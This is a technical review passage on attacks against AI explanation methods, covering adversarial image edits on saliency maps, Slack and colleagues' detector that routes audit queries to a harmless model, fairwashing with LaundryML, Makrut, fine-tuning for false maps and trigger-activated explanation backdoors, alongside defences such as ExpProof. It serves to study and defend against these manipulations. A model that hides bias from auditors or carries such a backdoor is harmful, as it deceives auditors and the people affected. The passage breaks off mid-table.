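If a value in the dog photograph is 200, the matching value in the cat picture is 80 and α is 0.06, the new value is 0.94 × 200 + 0.06 × 80 = 192.8. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so 192.8 would become 193. When α is 0.06, no value can change by more than 0.06 × 255, or about 15.

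The attack uses the runner-up class because the model already partly detects it in the photograph, so its features should disturb the explanation most. On CIFAR-10, a small image collection with ten classes, Pesce and colleagues found that the runner-up class always did at least as well as the average of the others. The attack was weaker when it used cat pictures ranked around 95th to 100th in confidence instead of the top few.

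The attack needs one explanation, one set of scores for the photograph and one set for each picture in the pool. With a pool of 500 cat pictures, that takes about 500 calls, and the attacker can reuse most of the results for the next photograph with the same runner-up. The attacker doesn't need to see the dog's explanation, but would need a further query to find out whether the edit changed the explanation or the label. The label is worth checking because the edit pushes the image towards the class most likely to overtake the right one.

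Pesce and colleagues measured the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new scores and dividing by the total size of the old ones. If the scores of three pixels go from 4, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 4, the change is 8/5, or 160%. The change can thus exceed 100% even when part of the map stays the same. The measure also counts some changes a reader would never see. If the original scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the change is 100%, yet the heatmap looks the same once the software rescales its colours.

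They added random Gaussian noise to the photographs as a baseline. The table gives the results for α = 0.06 and the top 10% of features on two pretrained models. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT explanations over several reference images to approximate Shapley values.

| Model and explanation method | Change from blending | Change from noise | Confidence change, blending | Confidence change, noise |
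|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 points | 0.46 points |
| ViT-B16, gradient saliency | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76 points | 0.46 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 points | 0.93 points |
| ResNet-18, gradient saliency | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50 points | 0.93 points |

On the transformer, blending changed the explanations nearly twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18 with DeepLIFT SHAP, blending changed them only slightly more than noise, and less than noise when fewer features were used. With the top 5% of features, blending changed the explanation by 39.8% and noise by 41.2%. With the top 1%, blending changed it by 17.8% and noise by 21.8%. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the baseline at equal values of α, which is true of the transformer but too broad for ResNet-18.

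Comparing noise and blending at the same α also favours blending, because blending disturbs the prediction more. On ResNet-18, stronger noise (α = 0.15, 10% of features) changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation by 73.6% and the confidence by 2.68 points. Blending changed the confidence by almost as much, 2.66 points, but the explanation by only 48.4%. Even on the transformer, noise could match blending. At α = 0.15 on 60% of the features, noise changed the explanation by 118.8% and the confidence by 2.44 points. In the table, blending changed the explanation slightly less, with a 2.41-point change in confidence. Blending's remaining advantage on the transformer is probably that its edit is fainter, since it used a much smaller α and changed fewer values.

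### Spoiling a map and choosing one

If noise does nearly as well as a designed attack, any end user who can upload a picture could spoil an explanation with almost no skill. Adding noise takes a few lines of code or a filter in a photo editor, and requires no scores, explanations or pool of images.

But the same result makes *eXIAA* less impressive as an attack, because the grain in a photograph from a poor camera might disturb the explanation about as much. In Ghorbani and colleagues' noise test, the map mostly kept its overall shape, so a radiologist would still look at roughly the same part of the scan. This could also be true of blending, since the percentages for it measure how much the scores changed, not which part of the image the map now highlights.

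Whether a spoiled relevance map deceives anyone depends on who reads it. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) includes the reader's expertise and the explanation's purpose among its conditions for a successful attack. An expert who sees relevance scattered over the background may stop trusting the explanation, which is a different kind of damage from leading a doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

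Steering the map to a chosen target is harder than just disturbing it, because almost any change to the image can disturb the map, but one direction of change moves it most directly towards the target. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction's typical alignment with any given direction is 1/√n, so with 150,528 pixel values a random edit makes about 1/388 of the progress of a well-aimed edit of the same size. AttaXAI uses its thousands of queries to find the right direction and keep correcting it. The circles used by Williams and colleagues help by reducing n. With 700 values to search, the typical alignment rises to about 1/26, although the best edit made of circles may be less effective than the best edit made of pixels.

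### What a service would have to provide

The requirements differ a good deal between the attacks:

| | AttaXAI | *eXIAA* | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | For every trial image | For the photograph and each picture in the pool | None |
| Explanations | A numerical map for every trial image | One numerical map | None |
| Other images | One, to supply the target map | A pool from the runner-up class | None |
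| Control of the submitted pixels | Exact | Exact | Approximate |
| Choice of the false map | Yes | No | No |

Both teams ran pretrained public models themselves rather than attacking a deployed service, and generated the explanations with Captum, an open software library. The attack procedure didn't use the models' internals, although the researchers had access to them. Tamam and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that a system returns scores and an explanation for every query, and cite three reviews of explainable AI in medicine. But a hospital can use explanations without giving anyone an interface that answers 50,000 queries with raw numbers.

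Programming interfaces come closest to providing what AttaXAI needs. A program that calls a model can receive scores and attributions as lists of numbers and can submit a file byte for byte. The person with this access may be an engineer at a customer firm, who has an ordinary account with the provider but isn't an end user in the everyday sense. As Oksuz and colleagues point out, a service that returns gradients reveals a lot even if its weights stay secret.

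Consumer and clinical software usually exposes less. It may show only one label, perhaps with a rounded percentage, and a coloured heatmap laid over the picture. An attacker could convert the colours back into approximate numbers, but AttaXAI compares trial images that differ only slightly, and the heatmap would hide any difference smaller than one shade. *eXIAA* would work better because it needs only the regions of the cat picture that scored highest, although a coarse heatmap would make its selection of individual colour values much cruder.

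When a service shows no explanations, an attacker can still generate them privately with LIME or Kernel SHAP. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) addresses how to produce gradient-like maps without access to the model's internals. Generating explanations this way would add a modest number of model calls to *eXIAA* but would make AttaXAI impractical, because AttaXAI needs a new explanation for every trial image. At 1,000 calls per explanation, 50,000 trials would take 50 million calls.

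The pool of images is the easiest requirement to meet for everyday photographs, but it is harder to meet for unusual medical scans. Control of the pixels depends on how an image reaches the model. Many upload systems resize or recompress pictures, which can erase a faint edit, though an attacker who gets feedback on every query can tune the edit to survive this. A patient in a scanner can't control individual pixels, unlike the patient with a disc. Someone who could reach the hospital's network might be able to, since *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) cites findings that imaging systems have the most security problems of any connected medical devices. It also notes that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. However, anyone who exploits those gaps is an intruder or an insider rather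 than an end user working through the ordinary interface.

An attacker who can read a model's written explanations does not need numerical maps. Baia et al. (2023), in *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, attacked a model that names the activity in a picture and gives its reason in a sentence. Using only the model's final output, which is text an end user can read on the screen, they altered images so that the reason no longer fitted the prediction. They did not restrict their edits to tiny pixel changes, so a person comparing the original and altered images may notice the difference.

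### Two studies behind the end-user claim

*Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) described a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations two years before AttaXAI, using tables of security data instead of images. The paper reports that, on three datasets, the attack changed the explanation either alone or together with the prediction. If the attack works as described, it is strong evidence that end users can manipulate explanations.

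Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, listed the attacker as "Anyone" and tried to reproduce the result. In their account, the attacker uses a small dataset to learn what normal inputs and explanations look like, then searches for the smallest change to an input that moves its explanation towards a target. The attacker needs example inputs, their explanations and a target explanation, but not the model's weights.

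Mia and Pritom had no code from the original study, so they rebuilt the attack from its description and ran it on 50 cases from each of four datasets. They counted an attempt as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came within a set distance of the target. The success rate was zero for phishing, malware and network intrusion, and 8% for fraudulent shopping websites. Kuppa and Le-Khac had reported a rate of at least 97.5% on a different malware dataset. The 50 attempts took 1.87 hours on the fastest dataset and 22.13 hours on the slowest, or almost half an hour per case.

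Even the success that Mia and Pritom illustrate is doubtful. The feature rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.975, so the order of importance had hardly changed. The attack had also given a web address a fractional length, which no real address can have. Pixels can be changed slightly and still form a valid image, but many columns of a table accept only whole numbers or a fixed set of categories. Mia and Pritom used a different model and different data, so their reconstruction might be at fault. Still, two specialists could not get the attack to work from its published description, so it is a poor example of an attack that anyone can carry out.

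The other study is the only one Pachl and colleagues cite for their statement that sophisticated end users might attack explanations. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning Explainability in Medical Image Analysis*, De Aguiar, Costa and colleagues (2023) used two well-known attacks, PGD and DeepFool, to alter chest X-rays and retinal scans, then inspected the resulting Grad-CAM heatmaps by eye. PGD repeatedly follows the model's gradient, and Tamam and colleagues class DeepFool as a white-box attack. Both need the model's parameters in their standard forms, so the study is not evidence that an end user could succeed through an ordinary interface.

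Both attacks also try to change the model's prediction. De Aguiar and colleagues measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images for which the model's answer changes. It reached 96% for PGD and 93% for DeepFool. Pachl and colleagues list the study among evasion attacks on explanations, even though they define these attacks as leaving the prediction unchanged.

The study does fit one part of their statement, that an end user might exploit available tools. PGD and DeepFool are standard methods with public implementations, and de Aguiar and colleagues released their code, so a determined user with the weights wouldn't have to invent a new method. Tamam and colleagues provide much better evidence for an attacker without the weights. Their attack came out well before the survey's March 2024 cut-off, but it is missing from its tables.

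## A company that hides its model's bias from LIME and SHAP

A provider can mislead people about its own model without searching for tiny changes to an image, because it runs the system and decides which model answers each query and what explanation accompanies the answer. Its likely targets are auditors who check the model for discrimination and customers who ask why they were turned down.

An auditor who can query the model can run LIME or Kernel SHAP independently, so the provider has to distort the auditor's calculation. A customer is much easier to deceive because they usually see only what the provider sends.

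### Telling real applicants from artificial ones

LIME and Kernel SHAP ask the model about made-up cases, and many of these look unlike anything the model would meet in ordinary use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built an attack on this difference. It combines the biased model f that the provider wants to use, a harmless model ψ, and a detector that guesses whether a query describes a real case:

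e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To train the detector, the provider takes a sample of real records and makes artificial copies the same way the explanation method does. It labels every record as real or artificial and trains a standard classifier on them. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

Suppose the bank from the loan example secretly refuses every woman. Its harmless model refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. A woman who earns 30,000, has missed three payments and has held her job for six years applies for a loan, and an auditor later runs LIME on the decision:

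1. The woman's application looks like any other, so the detector passes it to the biased model, which refuses her because she is a woman.
2. LIME makes artificial applicants by adding random noise to her values. One of them has 2.4 missed payments, 6.8 years in the job and a 0.3 in the column where a woman is 1 and a man is 0.
3. The detector recognises these applicants as artificial and passes them to the harmless model, which refuses those with two or more missed payments and approves the rest.
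4. LIME fits a linear model to these answers. Missed payments get a large weight and sex gets a weight near zero.
5. The auditor concludes that the bank refused her because of missed payments.

The explanation is convincing because she really has missed payments. If her record were clean, the harmless model would approve most of her artificial neighbours, and the explanation would fit the refusal badly.

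Kernel SHAP instead makes artificial applicants by keeping some of the woman's values and replacing the others with values from background data. Slack and colleagues used the centres of ten clusters of real records as this background data. Some of the resulting mixtures look ordinary, which probably makes them harder to detect. SHAP's contributions must also add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so the biased model's prediction for her own application always enters the calculation.

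### How often the bias disappeared

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, with risk scores for reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature.

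| Records | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed the LIME weight of race from −0.42 to 0.0 and that of the harmless feature from 0.0 to 0.42. The attack worked less well on SHAP, especially when the harmless model used two features. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP then tends to spread contributions across several features, including the biased one. They write in their introduction that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but their own SHAP results contradict this.

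The version built to fool SHAP discriminated less consistently than the one built to fool LIME. The LIME version gave the same answer as the biased model for every real case. The SHAP version matched it in 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of German Credit cases and 75% of Communities and Crime cases. The Communities and Crime system therefore discriminated least reliably, although it has the perfect SHAP result in the table. Its detector must have misclassified some real communities as artificial and sent them to the harmless model. This probably happened to more than a quarter of them, since the two models sometimes agree by chance.

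The German Credit test is the closest to what a bank could do, because its harmless model used a real column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. In the other two tests, Slack and colleagues added artificial columns to the records and used those as the harmless features. An auditor might well ask why a meaningless column decides who is high risk.

The attack can work even if the detector makes some mistakes. Slack and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy by F1, a score that reaches 1 only if the detector catches every artificial case and raises no false alarms. The attack on LIME worked very well once F1 passed 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but it improved gradually as F1 rose and needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely.

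The detector can make some errors without exposing the bias. If it misses a random share r of the artificial applicants, the weight on sex is roughly proportional to r and the weight on missed payments to 1 − r, so sex ranks first in the explanation only if the detector misses more than half. Errors in practice are more likely to expose the bias than random ones, because the artificial applicants most similar to the real one are the hardest to detect and LIME counts them most heavily.

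### What the provider has to know and control

The attack uses only the biased model's outputs, not its gradients, so the provider doesn't need to know the model's architecture or weights and could rent it from another company. Pachl and colleagues write that attacks which alter the model require the same knowledge as attacks on inputs. They are right about the access this attack needs but wrong about the knowledge. An engineer who controls the code between the model and the outside world could install the detector without seeing the weights, and the study's code is public. An end user couldn't install it, because an ordinary interface offers no way to replace the model behind it.

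The provider needs a sample of real records and a good guess at whether the auditor will use LIME or SHAP. Systems built to fool LIME failed against SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The exact settings mattered much less. Changing LIME's distance measure or neighbourhood width made no difference, and neither did using 5 or 15 clusters for SHAP instead of the 10 the provider expected.

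An auditor can use LIME and SHAP together to look for hidden bias. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with combinations of the two methods, and some were better at detecting the bias. A provider that expects an auditor to use both could train its detector on both kinds of artificial record, although Slack and colleagues didn't test this.

### Making the audit look like ordinary business

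The most direct defence is to query the model only with realistic cases. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) attributes the weakness to LIME adding the same kind of random noise to every record, regardless of what real records look like. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) takes its title from the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly until the tests ended. Realistic queries make it harder for a model to detect a test and switch to unbiased outputs in the same way.

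Realistic sampling has drawbacks. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) review several versions in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Neighborhood SHAP compares each person with similar people and weakens the attack, but Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether its explanations are as good as standard SHAP's. CLIME needs an expert to write rules for what a realistic record looks like, and it works only on discrete data.

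Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence keeps the artificial cases and looks for any where the model's answer differs from its decisions on the most similar real records. To get those decisions, the auditor collects real records and submits them to the model. In the bank example, the real records closest to the artificial woman with one missed payment are mostly women's, and the bank refused all of them. The harmless model approves her, so the auditor can spot the mismatch.

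If the model's answers to artificial cases are less normal overall than its answers to real ones, the auditor has evidence of an attack. The auditor can also apply this check to single cases to repair the explanation. In tests with LIME and SHAP, this exposed the features that the attack had hidden.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) evaluates finished explanations instead of single answers, using a quality score called AXE. On models disguised with Slack and colleagues' attack, the correct explanation always scored better than the false ones. This helps an auditor only if the correct explanation is among the candidates, which requires already suspecting the hidden feature.

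Realistic sampling stops the provider from recognising an audit by the content of a query, and with the check for abnormal answers, it can't treat artificial applicants differently from similar real ones without leaving evidence. Neither helps if the provider recognises the auditor in another way, such as by the account or a burst of similar queries. It could then send everything from that account to the harmless model, including the auditor's real records, and all the answers would be consistent. Carmichael and Scheirer exclude this case by assuming that the provider doesn't know when an audit takes place and learns only what is in the queries. An auditor could make this assumption more realistic by spreading queries over many ordinary accounts.

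Providers could also look for less conspicuous manipulations. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on SHAP that shuffle a model's outputs, because a vigilant auditor might notice the pattern. Its own attack makes many small changes that add up, and lets the attacker set the strength of the manipulation.

### When the provider writes the explanation

None of these defences helps a customer who can't query the model freely. A provider that supplies the explanations itself can leave the biased model as it is and explain a different one.

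Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this with an algorithm called LaundryML. It looks for a short list of rules, such as "refuse if missed payments exceed two, otherwise approve", that imitates the company's model but looks fairer. The algorithm searches for lists that make this sum small:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the company's model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the rules give them the favourable answer. A larger β puts more emphasis on looking fair. The algorithm produces many rule lists, 50 for each setting in the experiments, and the company chooses the one it likes best. The algorithm uses only the model's answers, and Aïvodji and colleagues ran it on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory.

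In the first scenario, a group of people sues the company and demands one explanation for all the decisions made about them. On census records, where the model predicted who had a high income, the best rule list cut unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058 and agreed with 90.8% of the model's answers. On the Florida records, it cut unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 but agreed with only 74.8%. About a quarter of that group would receive an explanation that contradicted the decision made about them, so someone would surely notice.

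Deceiving people one at a time is easier, because the company's rules then have to fit only one person's decision and look fair among similar people. LaundryML was tested on 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at 0.9, it found rules with no measured unfairness for every one of them.

The 2019 study suggested that a company that fairwashes might be caught, because the rules fitted new people slightly less well than the group they were made for. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets and found that the false explanations fitted new people about as well. The explanations also fitted other models trained for the same task, so a company could update its model and keep the old explanation.

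In the same study, simple explanatory models that were less than half as unfair as the company's model agreed with it in more than 81% of cases on COMPAS and more than 90% on the other three datasets. The result for one of these, a set of Taiwanese credit card records, is less impressive because the original models had gaps of only 1 to 4 percentage points between men and women.

The 2021 study proposes measuring how much unfairness can vary among explanations that fit the model well. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence of a fair model. An auditor can use the range to judge how much fairer a company could make its model look, but can't tell from it whether the company did so.

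A provider may not even need a second model. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get a convenient explanation without touching the model or the data:

- Switch to another explanation method.
- Change the method's settings, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood.
- Run a method that involves chance again and again until it produces something suitable.

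Goethals and colleagues' main examples are counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if their income were doubled, without mentioning that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group. Goethals and colleagues compared ten counterfactual algorithms on one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset and got widely different answers. They point out that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching between algorithms.

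Each of these explanations may be technically correct, so it is hard to prove that the bank lied. The method requires no knowledge of the model and hardly any skill. Goethals and colleagues focus on it partly because the person who supplies explanations may have no authority to change the model. A customer service employee who can choose between explanation methods could use it. Besides hiding discrimination, a company could pick explanations that deflect blame or encourage customers to buy something.

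### Why one explanation can't expose the lie

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the customer to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects someone for their skin colour will blame their shoes instead, and that person can check only that they are wearing those shoes and that they didn't get in.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved this formally. They divide the features into legitimate and discriminatory ones, and assume that a customer can check whether the explanation describes them correctly and fits the decision. The provider first makes its discriminatory decision. It then invents a model that uses only legitimate features and gives the same answer for this one customer, and explains that model instead.

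There is always a model that uses only legitimate features and gives the required decision, because it has to match only that one decision. When there are two possible decisions, exactly half of all models that use only legitimate features give the required one. A single explanation therefore can't show the customer whether the provider discriminates.

A provider can easily lie about a decision tree, which reaches its answer through yes-or-no questions. Suppose a club first asks whether a guest is 60 or older, and then turns away older guests who wear a disguise. To explain its refusal of a disguised guest of 62, the provider deletes the question about age and keeps the branch that this guest followed. According to the remaining tree, the club refuses anyone in disguise. That explanation fits this guest but is wrong for a disguised guest of 49, whom the club would admit.

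Le Merrer and Trédan call two such guests an incoherent pair, because they have identical legitimate features but receive different decisions. They prove that every discriminatory model has at least one such pair and that a legitimate model has none. Finding a pair therefore proves discrimination, but failing to find one proves nothing until the search has covered every possible input.

They tested how long the search might take by training 30 small neural networks on German Credit. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as discriminatory features, and replaced one applicant's values for these features with another's. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of pairs, and replacing only sex and marital status did so in 0.27%.

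The paper calculates from these rates that a customer would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% sure of finding an incoherent one, but those figures correspond to 99.9% certainty. For 99%, the customer would need about 107 and 1,704 pairs. Either number is far too high for a single loan applicant, and a provider can limit or block people who send many queries. A regulator with the power to demand access could test that many pairs, so the impossibility result is more discouraging for customers than for auditors.

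The search compares only decisions, so it works even if the provider gives no explanations. But it misses bias if the bank uses a legitimate feature as a stand-in for sex, because changing the sex on an application then won't change the decision.

### Proving that the explanation came from the right model

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested cryptography as a solution. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a customer check an explanation without seeing the model's weights. It combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment is a short string that the bank calculates from the weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

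For a loan applicant, the system works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. The applicant submits an application together with another random number.
3. The two numbers together determine which artificial applicants LIME will use, so the bank can't pick a convenient set.
4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the committed model answered for every artificial applicant and that the explanation follows from those answers.
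5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The zero-knowledge proof compares the error of the bank's linear model with a lower limit on the error of any such model. If the two are close, the bank's model must be close to the best one. The proof uses this check because repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting model inside it would be impractical.

Producing a proof for a small neural network with two layers of 16 units took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes, so an applicant could check one on a phone. The computation required of the provider is the bigger obstacle, because each explanation used 300 artificial applicants and the proof has to cover the model's answer to every one of them. A network of the size used for images would require far more computation.

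ExpProof prevents the provider from explaining a surrogate, as LaundryML and the bouncer do, and from using different models for different customers. It also rules out two of the tricks that Goethals and colleagues describe: rerunning LIME until the result looks good, and changing its settings from one customer to the next. The bank can still choose favourable settings before it commits to them, so an auditor would have to approve the settings as well as check the proofs.

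It is less clear whether ExpProof stops the attack by Slack and colleagues. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) cites that attack once as a manipulation of the model and once as a manipulation of the whole system, and both descriptions make sense. If the detector is a separate program that switches between two models, the bank can't commit to one model and keep switching. But the bank could train a single neural network to copy the combined behaviour of the detector and both models. ExpProof makes the network's architecture public but keeps its weights secret, so nothing would look unusual, and the proof would correctly confirm that this network produced the misleading explanation.

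### Makrut and a model that misleads LIME by itself

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) showed that LIME can mislead even when its queries verifiably reach the right model. The paper's attack, Makrut, changes the model itself and exploits the difference between its hard label (the final decision) and its soft label (the score or probability behind that decision). The hard label determines how people are treated, but LIME normally fits its linear model to the soft label.

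An invented example shows how much freedom this gives the company. A bank refuses anyone whose refusal score is above 0.5. Both models below refuse every woman and approve every man.

| Applicant | Score from the original model | Score from the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, missed payments | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Woman, no missed payments | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Man, missed payments | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Man, no missed payments | 0.05 | 0.05 |

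A linear model fitted to the four original scores, with equal weight on each, gives sex a weight of 0.90 and missed payments a weight of zero. The same model fitted to the altered scores gives sex 0.46 and missed payments 0.44. The explanation now makes the two look almost equally important, although missed payments still don't affect any decision. The bank could push sex below missed payments by also changing the model's answers for unrealistic applicants, whom it will never have to serve.

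An auditor who fitted the linear model to the four decisions instead of the scores would get the correct weights, 1 for sex and 0 for missed payments. The provider could then no longer alter the explanation by changing scores without changing decisions. But it could still give different decisions to artificial applicants, which is how Slack and colleagues' attack works.

Hegde and colleagues used Makrut to make LIME's explanations uninformative for an entire model, to hide the features that decided an unfair model's answers, and to plant a backdoor that produced an explanation of the attacker's choice when the input contained a particular pattern. The first two attacks suit a dishonest provider. The backdoor could also suit an insider who alters the model once and leaves someone with no further access, possibly an ordinary user, to trigger it.

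Makrut requires more control over the model than the detector attack, because the attacker has to change how the model behaves and not just which model handles a query. The attacker is therefore probably a developer or an insider who can replace the deployed model, as Pachl and colleagues would expect. The code is public, so the attack takes less skill, but it still requires the same access.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a provider from training a model to give biased predictions and explanations that hide the bias. The usual method is to add a term to the training objective that rewards false explanations. This also works against gradient-based explanation methods. The researchers suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the provider followed an agreed procedure with no such term, though the provider would still choose the training data.

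## Retraining a model so that its explanations mislead

Attacks that use training to build false explanations into a model date from 2019. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained working image classifiers until their saliency maps pointed to the wrong places, while their accuracy stayed nearly the same. Their motivating case is a lazy developer whose model for predicting income relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it so that the explanations a regulator sees no longer show the bias. They did this to a small network trained on income records. Race and sex no longer appeared important in its explanations, and its accuracy hardly changed.

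### Fine-tuning towards a false map

Training an existing model a little further is called fine-tuning. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make this sum small:

classification error + λ × explanation penalty

The first term is the usual training loss, which keeps the labels right. The second is large when the model's explanations are far from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. At each step, the attacker computes how the sum changes with every weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker needs the weights, a set of labelled images, code that can differentiate the explanation method, and a way to get the new model into use. Unlike attacks on single images, which start from one particular picture, this attack doesn't require seeing the images that the model will later explain.

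Heo and colleagues tried four penalties:

- Location fooling pulls every map towards the edges of the image, whatever the image shows.
- Top-k fooling removes relevance from the pixels that originally ranked highest.
- Centre-mass fooling pushes the map's centre away from its original position.
- Active fooling swaps the maps of two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

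They fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, using either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in the penalty. The original models labelled 72% to 76% of the validation images correctly, and the manipulation lowered that accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. A buyer might notice a three-point loss, but only if they knew the original model's accuracy.

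The table shows how often location fooling succeeded on 10,000 validation images. The columns for explanation methods not used in the penalty show how far the fooling spread. Heo and colleagues drew all the explanation maps at a late layer of the network and chose their own threshold for success.

| Model | Method in the penalty | LRP | Grad-CAM | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 87.5% | 0.8% | 66.8% |
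| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 5.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 83.2% | 42.1% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 26.6% | 35.7% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.4% | 81.8% | 92.1% |

Models retrained to fool LRP often fooled gradient saliency too, but those retrained to fool Grad-CAM mostly fooled only Grad-CAM. Heo and colleagues describe the attack as transferable, which is fair for some combinations of methods and badly wrong for others. A developer who doesn't know which method the regulator will use therefore can't be sure the attack will work.

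The success of active fooling depended heavily on the model. On VGG19, with LRP in the penalty, it worked for about 95% of 200 test images that combined elephants and fire engines, and it also affected Grad-CAM explanations. On DenseNet121 it almost never worked.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the retrained model had really started relying on the edges of the picture, which would make its new map correct. Using DenseNet121 after top-k fooling of Grad-CAM, they disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the predictions got worse. When they followed the original model's map, the two models' predictions worsened almost equally, so the retrained model still relied on much the same parts of the image. Following the false map's order did less damage than disturbing parts at random.

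SmoothGrad, which averages gradient saliency over many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. The VGG19 model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its top five predictions) fell by around 10 percentage points before the false maps looked convincing.

### Why a false explanation is always available

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent* (2020) that this weakness is not limited to a few networks. Noppel reports that they proved a manipulated model with an alternative explanation always exists. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the attacker can make the model behave however they like in the rest.

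The bank's scoring model can illustrate this. Suppose the application form records time in the current job twice, in years and in months. The bank adds this to the score:

100 × (months in job − 12 × years in job)

For every real applicant the bracket is zero, so no score or decision changes. But the slope for months is now 100 and the slope for years is 2 − 1,200 = −1,198, compared with −15 for missed payments. A gradient explanation would make missed payments look almost irrelevant next to time in the job.

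Anders and colleagues' defence keeps only the part of the explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. When a real applicant's years in the job go up by one, the months go up by twelve, so the combined effect is −1,198 + 12 × 100 = 2, the original weight. The defence doesn't require the original model, but whoever computes the explanation needs enough real data to work out how the columns vary together. Working this out is easy for two columns but much harder for photographs.

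### A backdoor that waits for a trigger

A model that highlights the edges of every photograph will eventually make someone suspicious. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, avoided this by making the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. They published the work in 2023 as *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*. The attacker plants the backdoor like this:

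1. Take a well-trained model and record its explanations of the training images.
2. Copy some of the images and stamp the trigger on the copies.
3. Give the clean images their correct labels and recorded explanations as targets, and give the stamped copies the label and explanation that the attacker wants.
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets, with a loss that adds the error in the labels to the distance from the target explanations.

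As in the attacks on single images, the attacker has to replace the ReLU units with softplus during the search and can put them back afterwards.

The first of three variants changes only the explanation. The second, the red herring, changes both the prediction and the explanation. The third, full disguise, changes the prediction but gives the explanation the original model would have given for the image without the trigger.

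Noppel gives results for ResNet20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 images. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square with a black border, covering 1.6% of the picture. Before the attack, the network was 91.9% accurate. The ranges below cover gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that uses LRP), each with two measures of the distance between maps. In the red-herring row, the false map shows a square.

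| Variant | Accuracy on clean images | Predictions on stamped images |
|---|---|---|
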